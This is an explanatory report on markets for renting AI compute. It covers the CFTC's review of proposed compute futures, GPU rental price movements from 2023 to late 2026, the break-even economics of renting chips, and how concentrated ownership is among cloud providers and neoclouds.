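The CFTC's request contains 23 questions in four groups, on the underlying market, manipulation, customer protection and perpetual futures, which have no end date. Its most probing question is whether it should allow a contract to settle on a price computed from data that it may be unable to observe, verify or monitor. It also asks how much compute is sold at public prices, what share the biggest producers have, whether units from different producers need quality adjustments, and whether listing futures would change how providers set and disclose prices. A hyperscaler that gives large private discounts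 might publish even less if others could trade on what it revealed.

Regulators limit how large a position one trader may hold. They base the limit on deliverable supply, the amount of a good that sellers could supply when a contract ends. Willkie's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), a law firm's guide to the request, points out that there is no settled way to measure deliverable supply for a good that buyers cannot store and that owners have mostly already promised to others. Counting every H100 in the world would give a generous limit, while counting only the idle, rentable ones might give a limit near zero during a shortage.

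### What the commenters answered

The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, addressed fungibility most directly. In Kalshi's view, the market can use separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200, each covering a particular exposure (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*).

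The alternative is a universal unit. When CME Group and Silicon Data announced their plans in May, they used a Standardized Compute Unit to convert between chips, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. One unit was an H100 running for an hour, and other chips counted as fixed multiples of it. But the right multiple depends on the job. The H200 has the same peak calculation rate as the H100 but can read its memory about 43 percent faster. The two are equal for work limited by arithmetic, but the H200 is clearly better when memory speed is the limit, as it often is in generating text. The chips' rents have also diverged at times. The contracts that CME Group specified in August avoid the conversion by covering one chip each, which is close to what Kalshi recommends. The drawback is that trading is spread over more contracts, with less in each.

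Ornn's letter asked the CFTC to apply the existing rules to compute in a principles-based way, keeping the established protections against manipulation, according to Lai (2026), *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*. That would spare Ornn from waiting for rules written specially for compute, but the existing rules still require a reliable settlement price from a liquid market. Ornn also helps to place spare GPU capacity with startups, as Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports, so it earns money in the market that its index measures.

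### A review that runs into 2027

CME Group had planned to start trading AI computing futures on 5 October 2026. On 21 September the CFTC told the exchange that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Carmen Li of Silicon Data called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of market.

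In November the Financial Times reported a further delay of at least 60 days, which would mean trading starts in early 2027 at the earliest. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese account of that report, says the CFTC planned more meetings with the firms that compile the indexes. A person familiar with the matter said the agency wanted the launch to succeed and would not let Wall Street rush it. The review of CME Group's contracts now runs to 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), a company announcement of 3 December.

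Trading has meanwhile begun elsewhere. The announced futures are for a venue authorised in Cyprus and open only to professional members. They settle on Compute Desk (2026)'s indexes of reserved capacity for four Nvidia chips. By July, Architect, which runs an exchange in Bermuda, was already offering perpetual futures on compute. These never expire, so regular payments between traders keep their price near the index. When the contract trades above the index, traders who have bought it pay those who have sold it, which discourages buying and pulls the price back.

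Kalshi is the main place to trade compute prices under American regulation. *Kripto türevleri yapay zeka hesaplama gücü piyasasına erken girdi*, a Turkish report on research by the brokerage Bernstein, explains that Kalshi's contracts are yes-or-no bets. A contract might pay $1 if a B200 rents for more than $7 an hour by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 40 cents, traders in effect put the chance at about 40 percent.

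Several such bets with the same end date add up to a forecast of the price. Suppose everyone is sure that the rent will be between $4 and $8, and that bets on its being above $5, $6 and $7 trade at 60, 30 and 10 cents. The expected rent is $4 plus the average chance of passing through each further dollar:

$4 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = $5.50

The 0.80 is the midpoint between a 100 percent chance that the price is above $4 and a 60 percent chance that it is above $5, and the other terms are calculated the same way. Kalshi began publishing forward curves for the B200, H200 and A100 in July. Bernstein's analysts read Kalshi's forward price for the B200 as $5.41, compared with a record rent of $7.39. They also found that early trading was thin and mostly speculative.

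*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that Terry Duffy of CME Group has asked why its contract faces a long review when Kalshi already offers something similar. He has a point about manipulation, because a one-cent push to the index changes a futures contract's value by only one cent per hour of computing, but it can decide who gets the whole dollar on a yes-or-no bet if the price is near the threshold. The main reason to treat them differently is that lenders and cloud providers would probably rely far more on CME's prices than on Kalshi's, so a bad benchmark at CME would do more damage.

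### Bandwidth, electricity and Carlton's conditions

The CFTC cites a 1984 article by the economist Dennis Carlton on why some futures markets succeed and others fail. Carlton looked for uncertain prices, since nobody needs to hedge a price that never changes, and for varieties of the good whose prices move together, so that one contract can serve many users. He also thought a market needed a large total value of trade, prices that governments do not control, and many potential traders, which are less likely when a few firms dominate the industry or supply themselves.

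Enron's attempt to trade network bandwidth met few of these conditions. In December 1999 the energy company agreed its first trade with Global Crossing, for a month of capacity on a line between New York and Los Angeles. It set up pooling points, where companies' networks met and Enron could switch traffic between them, so that one firm's line could stand in for another's. But the telephone companies owned most of the capacity and had little wish to make prices easy to compare. Most of the trading was among energy companies. Too many firms had also laid fibre, so prices fell steeply, and buyers who expect prices to keep falling have little reason to lock one in. Enron's broadband division lost $102 million in the second quarter of 2001, months before the company went bankrupt. Its accounting fraud makes the episode harder to draw lessons from, but the market was thin before the fraud came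 to light.

Electricity is a more encouraging comparison, although its futures market took two attempts to establish. The New York Mercantile Exchange, now part of CME Group, launched electricity futures in 1996 for physical delivery at two points in the western United States. Trading grew and then faded, and the exchange delisted the contracts in 2002. A year later it listed a cash-settled contract on prices in PJM, a large power market in the eastern states, and contracts of that kind became a lasting success. PJM's operator runs the auctions that set the price at each point on the grid and publishes the results. The contract was based on the average price across a hub of more than a hundred such points, which moved closely enough with local prices to be useful to many firms.

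| Carlton's condition | Bandwidth, 1999–2001 | PJM electricity, from 2003 | Compute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain prices | Weak: mostly falling | Met | Met |
| Varieties move together | Weak: separate routes | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Many traders, little self-supply | Not met | Met | Doubtful |
| Large value of trade | Not met | Met | Met, but mostly private |
| No government control of price | Mostly met | Mostly met | Met |

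Compute is better suited to trading than bandwidth was, chiefly because rents have moved sharply up as well as down. That could change. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down compute-trading startups partly because the shortage might be temporary. Another worry is how quickly chips are replaced. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that new generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 12-month contract could be out of date when the contract ends. This is a serious problem for a contract that delivers chips, but a smaller one for a contract on rents, which can keep tracking the rent of an aging H100 as long as enough people still rent it.

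The computing market has no operator like PJM's, which publishes prices from the auctions where the power is sold. The nearest substitute would be to require large sellers to report their deals to the index compilers or the regulator, much as the CFTC's question about sharing information suggests. Without that requirement, the contracts may best suit customers who are unlikely to use them. CME's contracts are small enough for a startup with ten chips, and the listed fees for non-members come to about $7 on roughly $2,000 of computing. But startups that rent by the hour rarely have anyone to run a hedge. The labs that do have such staff mostly sign private deals for large blocks, and the index leaves out those prices.

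## What rental prices since 2023 show

Enough rental prices have become public since 2023 to trace the main movements. The hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 fell by about three quarters in two years, then partly recovered in 2026, when rents for newer chips more than doubled. Some rents began to slip in November 2026.

### From $8 to under $2

H100s became widely available in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. *$2 H100s*, a 2024 history of the market by Cheah, a co-founder of an AI inference company, puts the first rents at about $4.70 an hour, with some buyers paying over $8. At $4.70, an owner recovered the investment in under 18 months. A Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic dates the $8 peak to early 2024, when, according to Cheah, several providers were already charging about $2.85. The peak was probably in 2023, since Cheah wrote much closer to the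 event.

By August 2024, bidders could rent a few H100s for days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour each. Startups had signed contracts of three years or more at $3 to $4 an hour, often paying much of it in advance, and then waited six months or longer for delivery. While they waited, Meta released Llama 3, and many of them decided that adapting a free model was cheaper than training their own. Having already paid for chips they no longer needed, they were better off renting them out at a low price than leaving them idle. The largest labs were also leaving rented clusters for bigger ones of their own. H100s in big clusters with fast networks still rented for $2.90 an hour or more.

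Prices kept falling through the middle of 2025. Amazon's cloud business cut its prices for Nvidia chips by as much as 45 percent that June, according to the newsletter ARPU. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reports that Cast AI, a firm that helps companies reduce their cloud bills, found an H100 server 88 percent cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. That is a steeper fall than other sources show, and the firm also found that prices vary greatly by region. The decline had stopped by November 2025, when a16z's *Charts of the Week* described H100 rents as stable and noted that CoreWeave's H100 customers were renewing at prices only 5 percent lower.

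### The rise of 2026

SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for inference rose sharply from coding agents, which call a model many times for each task, and from image and video generation. Supply fell short. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some data-centre owners then delayed or dropped projects that no longer made financial sense.

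Spot rents for newer chips moved later and much further. Tunguz reports that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* gives a price of $8.77 on 20 October. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, gives $8.92 by early December. SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild rise over those last three months.

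| Date | Chip | Hourly rent | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $4.70 to over $8 | Market rents | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | H100 | $2.85 | Several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | H100 | $1 to $2 | Auctions of small lots | Cheah |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
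| March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn index | Tunguz |
| April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn index | Tunguz |
| October 2026 | B200 | $8.77 | Ornn index | Tunguz |

Press reports disagree about the size of the rise. Asianet Newsable reports that H200 rents have risen 160 percent since January and H100 rents 35 percent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news item, gives 143 and 54 percent. Both rely on *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), a post for the venture firm a16z that includes two charts of Ornn's data. The first chart shows the change since January. The second compares each rent with a line that falls in equal steps over six years, the life many owners assume for a chip. The Russian item presents figures from the second chart as the rise since January.

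| Chip | Rise since January | Height above the six-year line | Line compared with January's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% | 7% above |
| B200 | 120% | 111% | 4% above |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% | 5% below |
| H100 | 35% | 54% | 12% below |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the H200, 2.60 ÷ 2.43 is 1.07, so the line in October was still 7 percent above the chip's January rent. H200 rents had fallen faster than the line before the year began, so part of the 160 percent rise only closed that gap.

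Some of the dollar prices are harder to reconcile. If the B200's rental price rose 120 percent to about $8.77, it was about $4 in January, yet Ornn's index stood at $2.31 in early March. Rents may have dropped by more than 40 percent in between, or Ornn may have revised the index. Rents have clearly risen, but the percentage increase depends heavily on the starting date.

Sellers also got better terms. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the price of an H100-hour booked in advance from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October.

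Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. This can happen because better software gets more tokens out of each chip-hour. But a company that rents chips to sell tokens must produce four times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same margin if its rent doubles and its token price halves.

### The easing of November 2026

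On 25 November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which had begun renting out AI chips on a large scale, had lowered its asking price for Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that the price fell from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of 20 to 35 percent. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that the cut applied to small clusters on short terms, not to long contracts. SpaceX was also looking for a tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly did not plan to keep, and was asking about $5 an hour when Ornn's transaction price was $6.53. Elon Musk says Anthropic will probably go on renting from SpaceX.

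On 4 December SemiAnalysis added that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, a rack-scale version of the same chip, had fallen 10 percent in November. For many contracts this was the first monthly fall, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers. Even one that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business was doing so, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*.

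In the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, but the B200's rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, and prices for the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

New Street Research, a firm of analysts, thinks SpaceX simply moved its price for small customers towards what large ones already paid. This fits well with the $900 million a month that Google reportedly pays SpaceX for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11.20 per chip per hour, which is in the middle of the new range. New Street's explanation doesn't account for why contract prices fell for other sellers, or why SpaceX would offer 50,000 H200s for less than the going rate.

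More supply explains those lower prices better. New B300 and GB300 clusters came online throughout 2026, and SpaceX plans to add the next generation of chips in 2027, so it has reason to fill its current machines. Startups that sublet their servers also add supply in small lots, which is consistent with Musk's claim that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. The H200 block doesn't fit his claim well, though, because it is very large and offered at a discount.

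Export rules may also have freed some capacity. According to CafeF, new American restrictions on shipping advanced chips and servers to some countries left a surplus in parts of Asia. Parekh (2026) argues in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free chips for American labs in the short term. A rule change should cause a one-time drop in rents, and the CFi.CN summary describes a small dip of this kind in on-demand rents.

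Tighter lending lowers rents now but raises them a year or two later. Startups that can't raise money rent less and sublet what they have, while data-centre owners that can't borrow build less. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 percent in late November, according to *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal newsletter (Waters, 2026), while ten-year US Treasury notes yielded 4.93 percent.

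The indexes that stayed fairly stable in late November draw mostly on neocloud prices and provide little information about hyperscalers. The Information also reported that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped sharply. If that is right, spot rents and long-contract prices were moving differently. Both can be accurate, because long-contract prices also reflect expected future rents. A buyer who expects to pay $9 an hour this year and $5 next year should accept a two-year contract at about $7, even if today's rent hasn't moved. A sharp drop in long-contract prices would mean that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to end.

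### What an hour costs to supply

A rent is high or low only in comparison with cost. The earlier break-even examples assumed 7,000 rented hours a year. With the hours free to vary, the formula is:

break-even rent = (K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + M) ÷ H

K is the cost of the chip plus its share of the server, network and installation, r is the interest rate, n is the number of years the chip earns money, M is the yearly running cost and H is the number of hours rented in a year. The first term is the yearly loan instalment from the earlier examples.

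Cheah puts K at $50,000 or more for an H100, including maintenance. That still looks reasonable, since Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, which tracks sellers' asking prices, has new H100 servers at $40,555 a chip and B300 servers at $68,035. Adding the same $9,445 for everything outside the server gives about $77,500 for a B300. Running costs are small by comparison. Electricity for an H100 costs about 9 cents an hour, and LLM Inference Anatomy's *Unit Economics*, a teaching website, puts operations at 10 to 12 cents. That makes about 20 cents, and 25 cents is a fair guess for the B300, which draws more power. (The 60 cents in the earlier examples included upkeep, which is part of the $50,000 here.)

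A borrowing rate of 6 percent is about what a very strong company might pay when the government pays 4.93 percent, and 18 percent is the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. The table assumes a five-year life.

| Chip | Share of hours rented | Break-even at 6% | Break-even at 18% | Late-2026 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90% | $1.73 | $2.25 | $2.74 |
| H100 | 60% | $2.59 | $3.38 | $2.74 |
| B300 | 90% | $2.61 | $3.42 | $10.85 |
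| B300 | 60% | $3.92 | $5.13 | $10.85 |

For the first row, the yearly payment is $11,870 and running costs are $1,752. Dividing the total by 7,884 hours gives $1.73 an hour. Cheah reached a similar figure with a different method, estimating that an owner would lose money if H100 rents started below $1.65.

Renting out a B300 appears much more profitable than renting out an H100. Someone who buys a new H100 and rents it out at $2.74 an hour makes a modest profit if the chip is rarely idle, but loses money if credit is expensive and the chip is often idle. A B300 at $10.85 an hour earns at least twice its cost in every case, and at 90 percent use it pays for itself in about 11 months. The CFi.CN summary gives a payback period of about nine months for the B200.

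The break-even price depends heavily on how long a chip keeps earning. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google only shut down its last P100 servers in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, while sceptics argue for a three-year life. A three-year life raises the H100's lowest break-even price from $1.73 to $2.60, while a six-year life lowers it to $1.51.

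Few owners get the spot price for every hour, so the B300's margin could be overstated, though large deals don't suggest that it is. SemiAnalysis says that large clusters available soon cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year. At roughly 480,000 GB300 chips per gigawatt, that is about $11.90 per chip-hour, close to what Google pays. But Tunguz derives an average of only $5.27 from SpaceX's share-offering documents, and revenue of $2.44 per chip-hour from its third-quarter results. The lower figures may include older chips or chips that SpaceX uses itself. An owner who earned $2.44 on a new B300 would lose money in every case in the table.

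The industry as a whole was earning much less than the B300's margin suggests, at least in early 2026. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter and had $21 billion of depreciation. The remaining $4 billion had to cover electricity, staff and interest. Most of the rise in spot rents came after that quarter.

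### Scarcity rent or market power

A price far above cost can be a scarcity rent, the gain that owners make when capacity can't grow quickly. Suppose that 100 people own one chip each and rent them all out. The price settles at what the hundredth-highest bidder will pay, even if that is five times the cost of the chip. A single firm that owned all 100 could use its market power to switch off 20 and raise the price to what the eightieth-highest bidder will pay. The two cases are hard to tell apart from price and cost alone.

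Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, makes the scarcity case without mentioning market power. Patel calculates that if an H100 could run an AI equivalent to a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the spot price. Patel concedes that millions of extra engineers would make each one less valuable. On this view, while chips are scarce, rents follow what customers can earn from a chip, and the cost of the chip affects only how fast supply catches up.

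Several facts suggest that working capacity is scarcer than the chips themselves. A buyer who expected to rent out a B300 at $10.85 an hour for five years, with 90 percent of its hours rented, could afford about $260,000 for it even at 18 percent interest. Sellers were asking $68,035. Buyers must either expect rents to fall quickly or be unable to find a site with power for the chips. Investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames a lack of power, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'*. When Musk asked publicly to rent GB300s in December, he wanted only machines that were already online.

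Owners may still have had a reason to hold capacity back. Suppose that a firm has a share s of the capacity on offer, that an hour rents for P and costs c to run, and that use falls by ε percent when rents rise by 1 percent. Taking an hour off the market costs the firm P − c and raises the rent on all its other hours. It comes out ahead if:

s > ε × (P − c) ÷ P

At B300 prices the last fraction is almost one, so a firm gains by leaving chips idle if its share exceeds ε. A share of about 20 percent is enough if a 1 percent rise in rents reduces use by only 0.2 percent, but the firm needs nearly the whole market if use falls by 1 percent. SemiAnalysis describes demand as fairly insensitive to price for now, because it thinks AI tools return several times what they cost, and this insensitivity makes the condition easier to meet. Long contracts make it harder to meet, because a firm that has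 already sold its hours for five years gains nothing from higher rents on them, so only hours up for renewal count towards s.

Idle chips during a shortage would therefore be the best evidence of market power, and no one has reported them on any scale. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis approached for even 64 H100s or H200s had none left. The idle servers found in late 2026 were held by tenants trying to get rid of them. Owners postponed projects in the first quarter, but the high price of servers is enough to explain that. Regulators could check properly by asking large owners for monthly utilisation figures that include chips reserved for internal use and left idle.

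High rents during the first shortage drew in new sellers and resellers, and prices then fell, as they should if scarcity had kept them high. By October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour, about the $1.73 at which a well-financed owner with few idle chips breaks even. Firms with the power to hold prices up would probably have done so then. Margins on the newest chips are larger in 2026, but those margins have lasted less than a year. If they stayed this high through 2028, after the delayed data centres had opened, they would be much harder to attribute to scarcity.

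The response of rents to new sellers is another test of competition. SpaceX became a large seller in 2026 and cut its price in November, as competition predicts, but the B200 index rose in the same week. A researcher with deal records could compare rents before and after a new cluster opens, both for the chips it offers and for other chips. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, expects rents to go into "freefall" if supply ever passes demand, as the price of telecoms capacity did after 2000. Such a fall would help show whether owners have market power, because competing owners would keep renting until prices reached their running costs, while owners with market power would shut machines down to slow the fall.

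Some current prices seem to reflect market power more than scarcity. In October, Amazon charged $5.97 for an H100-hour, more than twice the $2.74 that neocloud customers paid. Scarcity affects both prices, so the gap probably reflects Amazon's extra services and its power over customers who can't easily switch providers. CoreWeave's longer minimum contract could have a similar effect. A company that signed for three years in April 2026 will pay that spring's price until 2029, even if the shortage ends next summer.

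## How many suppliers there are and whether new ones can enter

Rents far above cost should attract new sellers, and they did in 2026. SpaceX began renting out capacity and became one of the ten largest cloud providers within the year, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). CoreWeave doubled its working capacity in nine months. But the largest owners were also adding capacity, so new sellers could enter without making the market less concentrated.

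### Shares of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter. Dozens of smaller clouds were buying chips during those two years, but the compute held by all other owners combined grew more slowly than that of the five largest.

Epoch AI estimates who owns which chips from chip makers' sales, because no one keeps a register. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch checks these estimates against each firm's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11 to about 13 percent because the older figure implied that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. It counts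 all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's.

The method leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it counts a data centre as Meta's or Google's even where outside investors own part of it. For some firms and years the estimates are guesses based on very little data, so their ranges are wider.

Epoch had not finalised its 2026 data when it published the 71 percent figure. Nvidia's sales shifted towards smaller buyers during 2026, so the trend may have reversed since then. However, those sales exclude the TPUs and Trainium chips that Google and Amazon also add to their fleets.

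Epoch's totals allow a rough Herfindahl-Hirschman index of ownership. Google's 25 percent share contributes 25² = 625 points. The other four firms hold 46 percent together. If their shares were equal, they would add 529 points, for a total of 1,154. If their shares were proportional to Epoch's estimates of what each bought from Nvidia in 2025 (Microsoft 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13, Amazon 9 and Oracle 7 to 8), the total would be about 1,245. The smaller owners hold the remaining 29 percent and add at most 174 points if none has more than 6 percent. The index is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,420, as concentrated as a market of seven to nine equal owners.

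If the five had the same relative sizes in early 2024 as at the end of 2025, their contribution to the index rose from about 980 to 1,245 between those dates. Ownership became more concentrated while H100 rents fell by most of their 2023 value.

All of these figures are below 1,800, the threshold for high concentration in the 2023 merger guidelines. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a legal review from October, still treats those guidelines as current. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, so compute ownership would have looked even less worrying under them.

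### Shares of cloud revenue

Synergy Research Group estimates cloud providers' quarterly revenue. Its figures below come from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) and ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). The last column is calculated from the three shares.

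| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI from these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| January–March 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| April–June 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 1,409 |
| July–September 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

The index in the first row matches the 1,410 that Akimitsu reports for the cloud, so Akimitsu's figure very probably counts only the three largest firms. In the latest quarter Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 each. Another dozen firms had about 1 percent each. Including all these firms raises the latest index to about 1,354.

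The index hardly moved for three quarters and then dropped by more than 100 points. About two thirds of the fall since 2025 comes from Amazon's and Google's shares becoming more equal, rather than from newcomers. Amazon lost three percentage points while Google gained three. The rest of the fall comes from Microsoft losing one percentage point. Synergy rounds shares to whole percentages, which can move the index by up to 60 points in any quarter.

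Cloud revenue is a poor guide to AI capacity. AI-specific services make up only about a third of it, according to TelecomTV. Synergy counts what customers pay for access to Anthropic's models, so Anthropic has the same share as CoreWeave even though it owned almost no chips at the end of 2025. When Anthropic rents a chip from Amazon and sells the model's output, both firms' revenue can include the same hour of computing.

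### Counting relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of business relationships from news, press releases and company blogs rather than company accounts. Software searches the web for these sources, and a language model extracts every relationship it finds. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links, such as Amazon investing in Anthropic or IBM using OpenAI's models. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and one had the wrong status.

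An index built on links like these will usually be much lower than one built on chips, because it counts every link equally, however many chips are involved. If one owner leases 50,000 chips to a lab and ten small clouds each rent 100 chips to one customer, the index based on links is 909, the same as for eleven equal suppliers. Measured in chips, the large owner has a 98 percent share and the index is about 9,600.

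The search started from 36 organisations that develop models. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia are on that list, but Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius are not, so the data probably undercount the neoclouds' deals. A contract that reporters mention in twelve different months counts as twelve links. The network can show who depends on whom, for instance where a supplier has also invested in its customer, but not what share of capacity any company controls.

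### An index for merchant capacity

A customer needs to know how many firms would rent it the chips, and none of these measures was designed to count them. Epoch's ownership data come closest, after subtracting Meta's chips and whatever part of its fleet Google keeps for itself.

Removing two of the largest owners changes the Herfindahl-Hirschman index little. If Google rents out half of its chips, Microsoft has about 25 percent of merchant capacity, Google 17, Amazon 11 and Oracle 9. The index is then between 1,110 and 1,410, depending on how the smaller owners divide the rest. If Google rents out nothing, the range is 1,200 to 1,630.

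These estimates are probably too low. They count every Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle chip as available to outsiders, and they include Chinese owners, whom an American lab would hardly consider. The larger problem is that most merchant capacity is already rented. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave described itself as "effectively sold out" in August 2026. Someone who needs a cluster next month can choose only among the few owners with free capacity, and SpaceX, which is trying to rent out 50,000 H200s, could be a large part of that much smaller market. No one publishes figures for uncommitted capacity, so its concentration is unknown, although that is the figure that matters most to a startup.

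### What the new sellers earn and owe

Neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), and CoreWeave's $5.1 billion was about a fifth of that. By the second quarter of 2026, nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers. CoreWeave and Nebius, shown below, publish full accounts. CoreWeave's figures come from its own results (CoreWeave, 2026), and most of Nebius's come from Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026).

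| July–September 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Growth in a year | 168% | 571% |
| Operating income | $207 million | $50 million |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Contracted future business | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |

CoreWeave's quarterly interest bill of $846 million was four times its operating income. It owes about $46.9 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), which implies an average interest rate of roughly 7 percent a year. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, calculates that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2 to 3 percent on invested capital. A firm that borrows at 7 percent and earns 3 percent loses more as it grows, unless new contracts pay much better than old ones. CoreWeave's new contracts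 may well do so, since it raised its prices by 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter.

Nebius looks healthier, but about $325 million of its revenue was a one-off from an arrangement in which partners pay for the computing capacity and Nebius supplies the design and software. Without it, Nebius would almost certainly have made an operating loss. Nebius expects to break even before tax by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026), while CoreWeave is aiming for an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028. Both targets depend on demand holding up for another year or more.

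SpaceX entered differently, using chips that its AI business, xAI, had already bought for its own models. This let it quickly reach 3 percent of cloud revenue, about $5 billion a quarter, which is more than CoreWeave earns. Such an entrant needs no new site or lender, but few other firms are in this position, and most of them are hyperscalers.

*CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. CoreWeave was more likely waiting for better prices or keeping room for customers other than its biggest ones than using market power to raise rents. Its revenue is only about 6.5 percent of AI cloud sales, if AI is a third of the cloud market. A firm that small would profit from leaving chips idle only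 if a 1 percent rise in rents reduced use by less than about 0.07 percent, which is hard to believe.

### A few tenants

At the start of 2025 a single customer accounted for about 85 percent of CoreWeave's contracted business. By that November no customer had more than about 35 percent, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025). This is a large improvement, but the new customers were also very large. CoreWeave (2025) put OpenAI's commitments at up to $22.4 billion and a new contract with Meta at up to $14.2 billion, out of a total of $55.6 billion. Even if OpenAI's share is counted as only 35 percent, the two make up about 60 percent of the total. Their shares alone give a concentration index of about 1,875 for CoreWeave's customers, higher than any of the estimates above for sellers.

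CoreWeave's contracted business has more than doubled since then, and it has more customers. Its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) records that nine of its ten largest customers had signed more than one contract, and one unnamed hyperscaler had signed six. These repeat contracts suggest that customers value the service, but they also mean that much of the growth comes from the same few firms.

CoreWeave's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $2,256 million in the third quarter. If a customer with 35 percent of its revenue stopped paying, the chips it rented stood idle and costs did not fall, those earnings would drop to about $975 million. That is barely more than the quarter's interest and less than the $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest that CoreWeave expects to pay in the next quarter. In a shortage, CoreWeave could find another tenant within weeks. But a customer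 as large as OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI had fallen, and other tenants would then be cutting back too.

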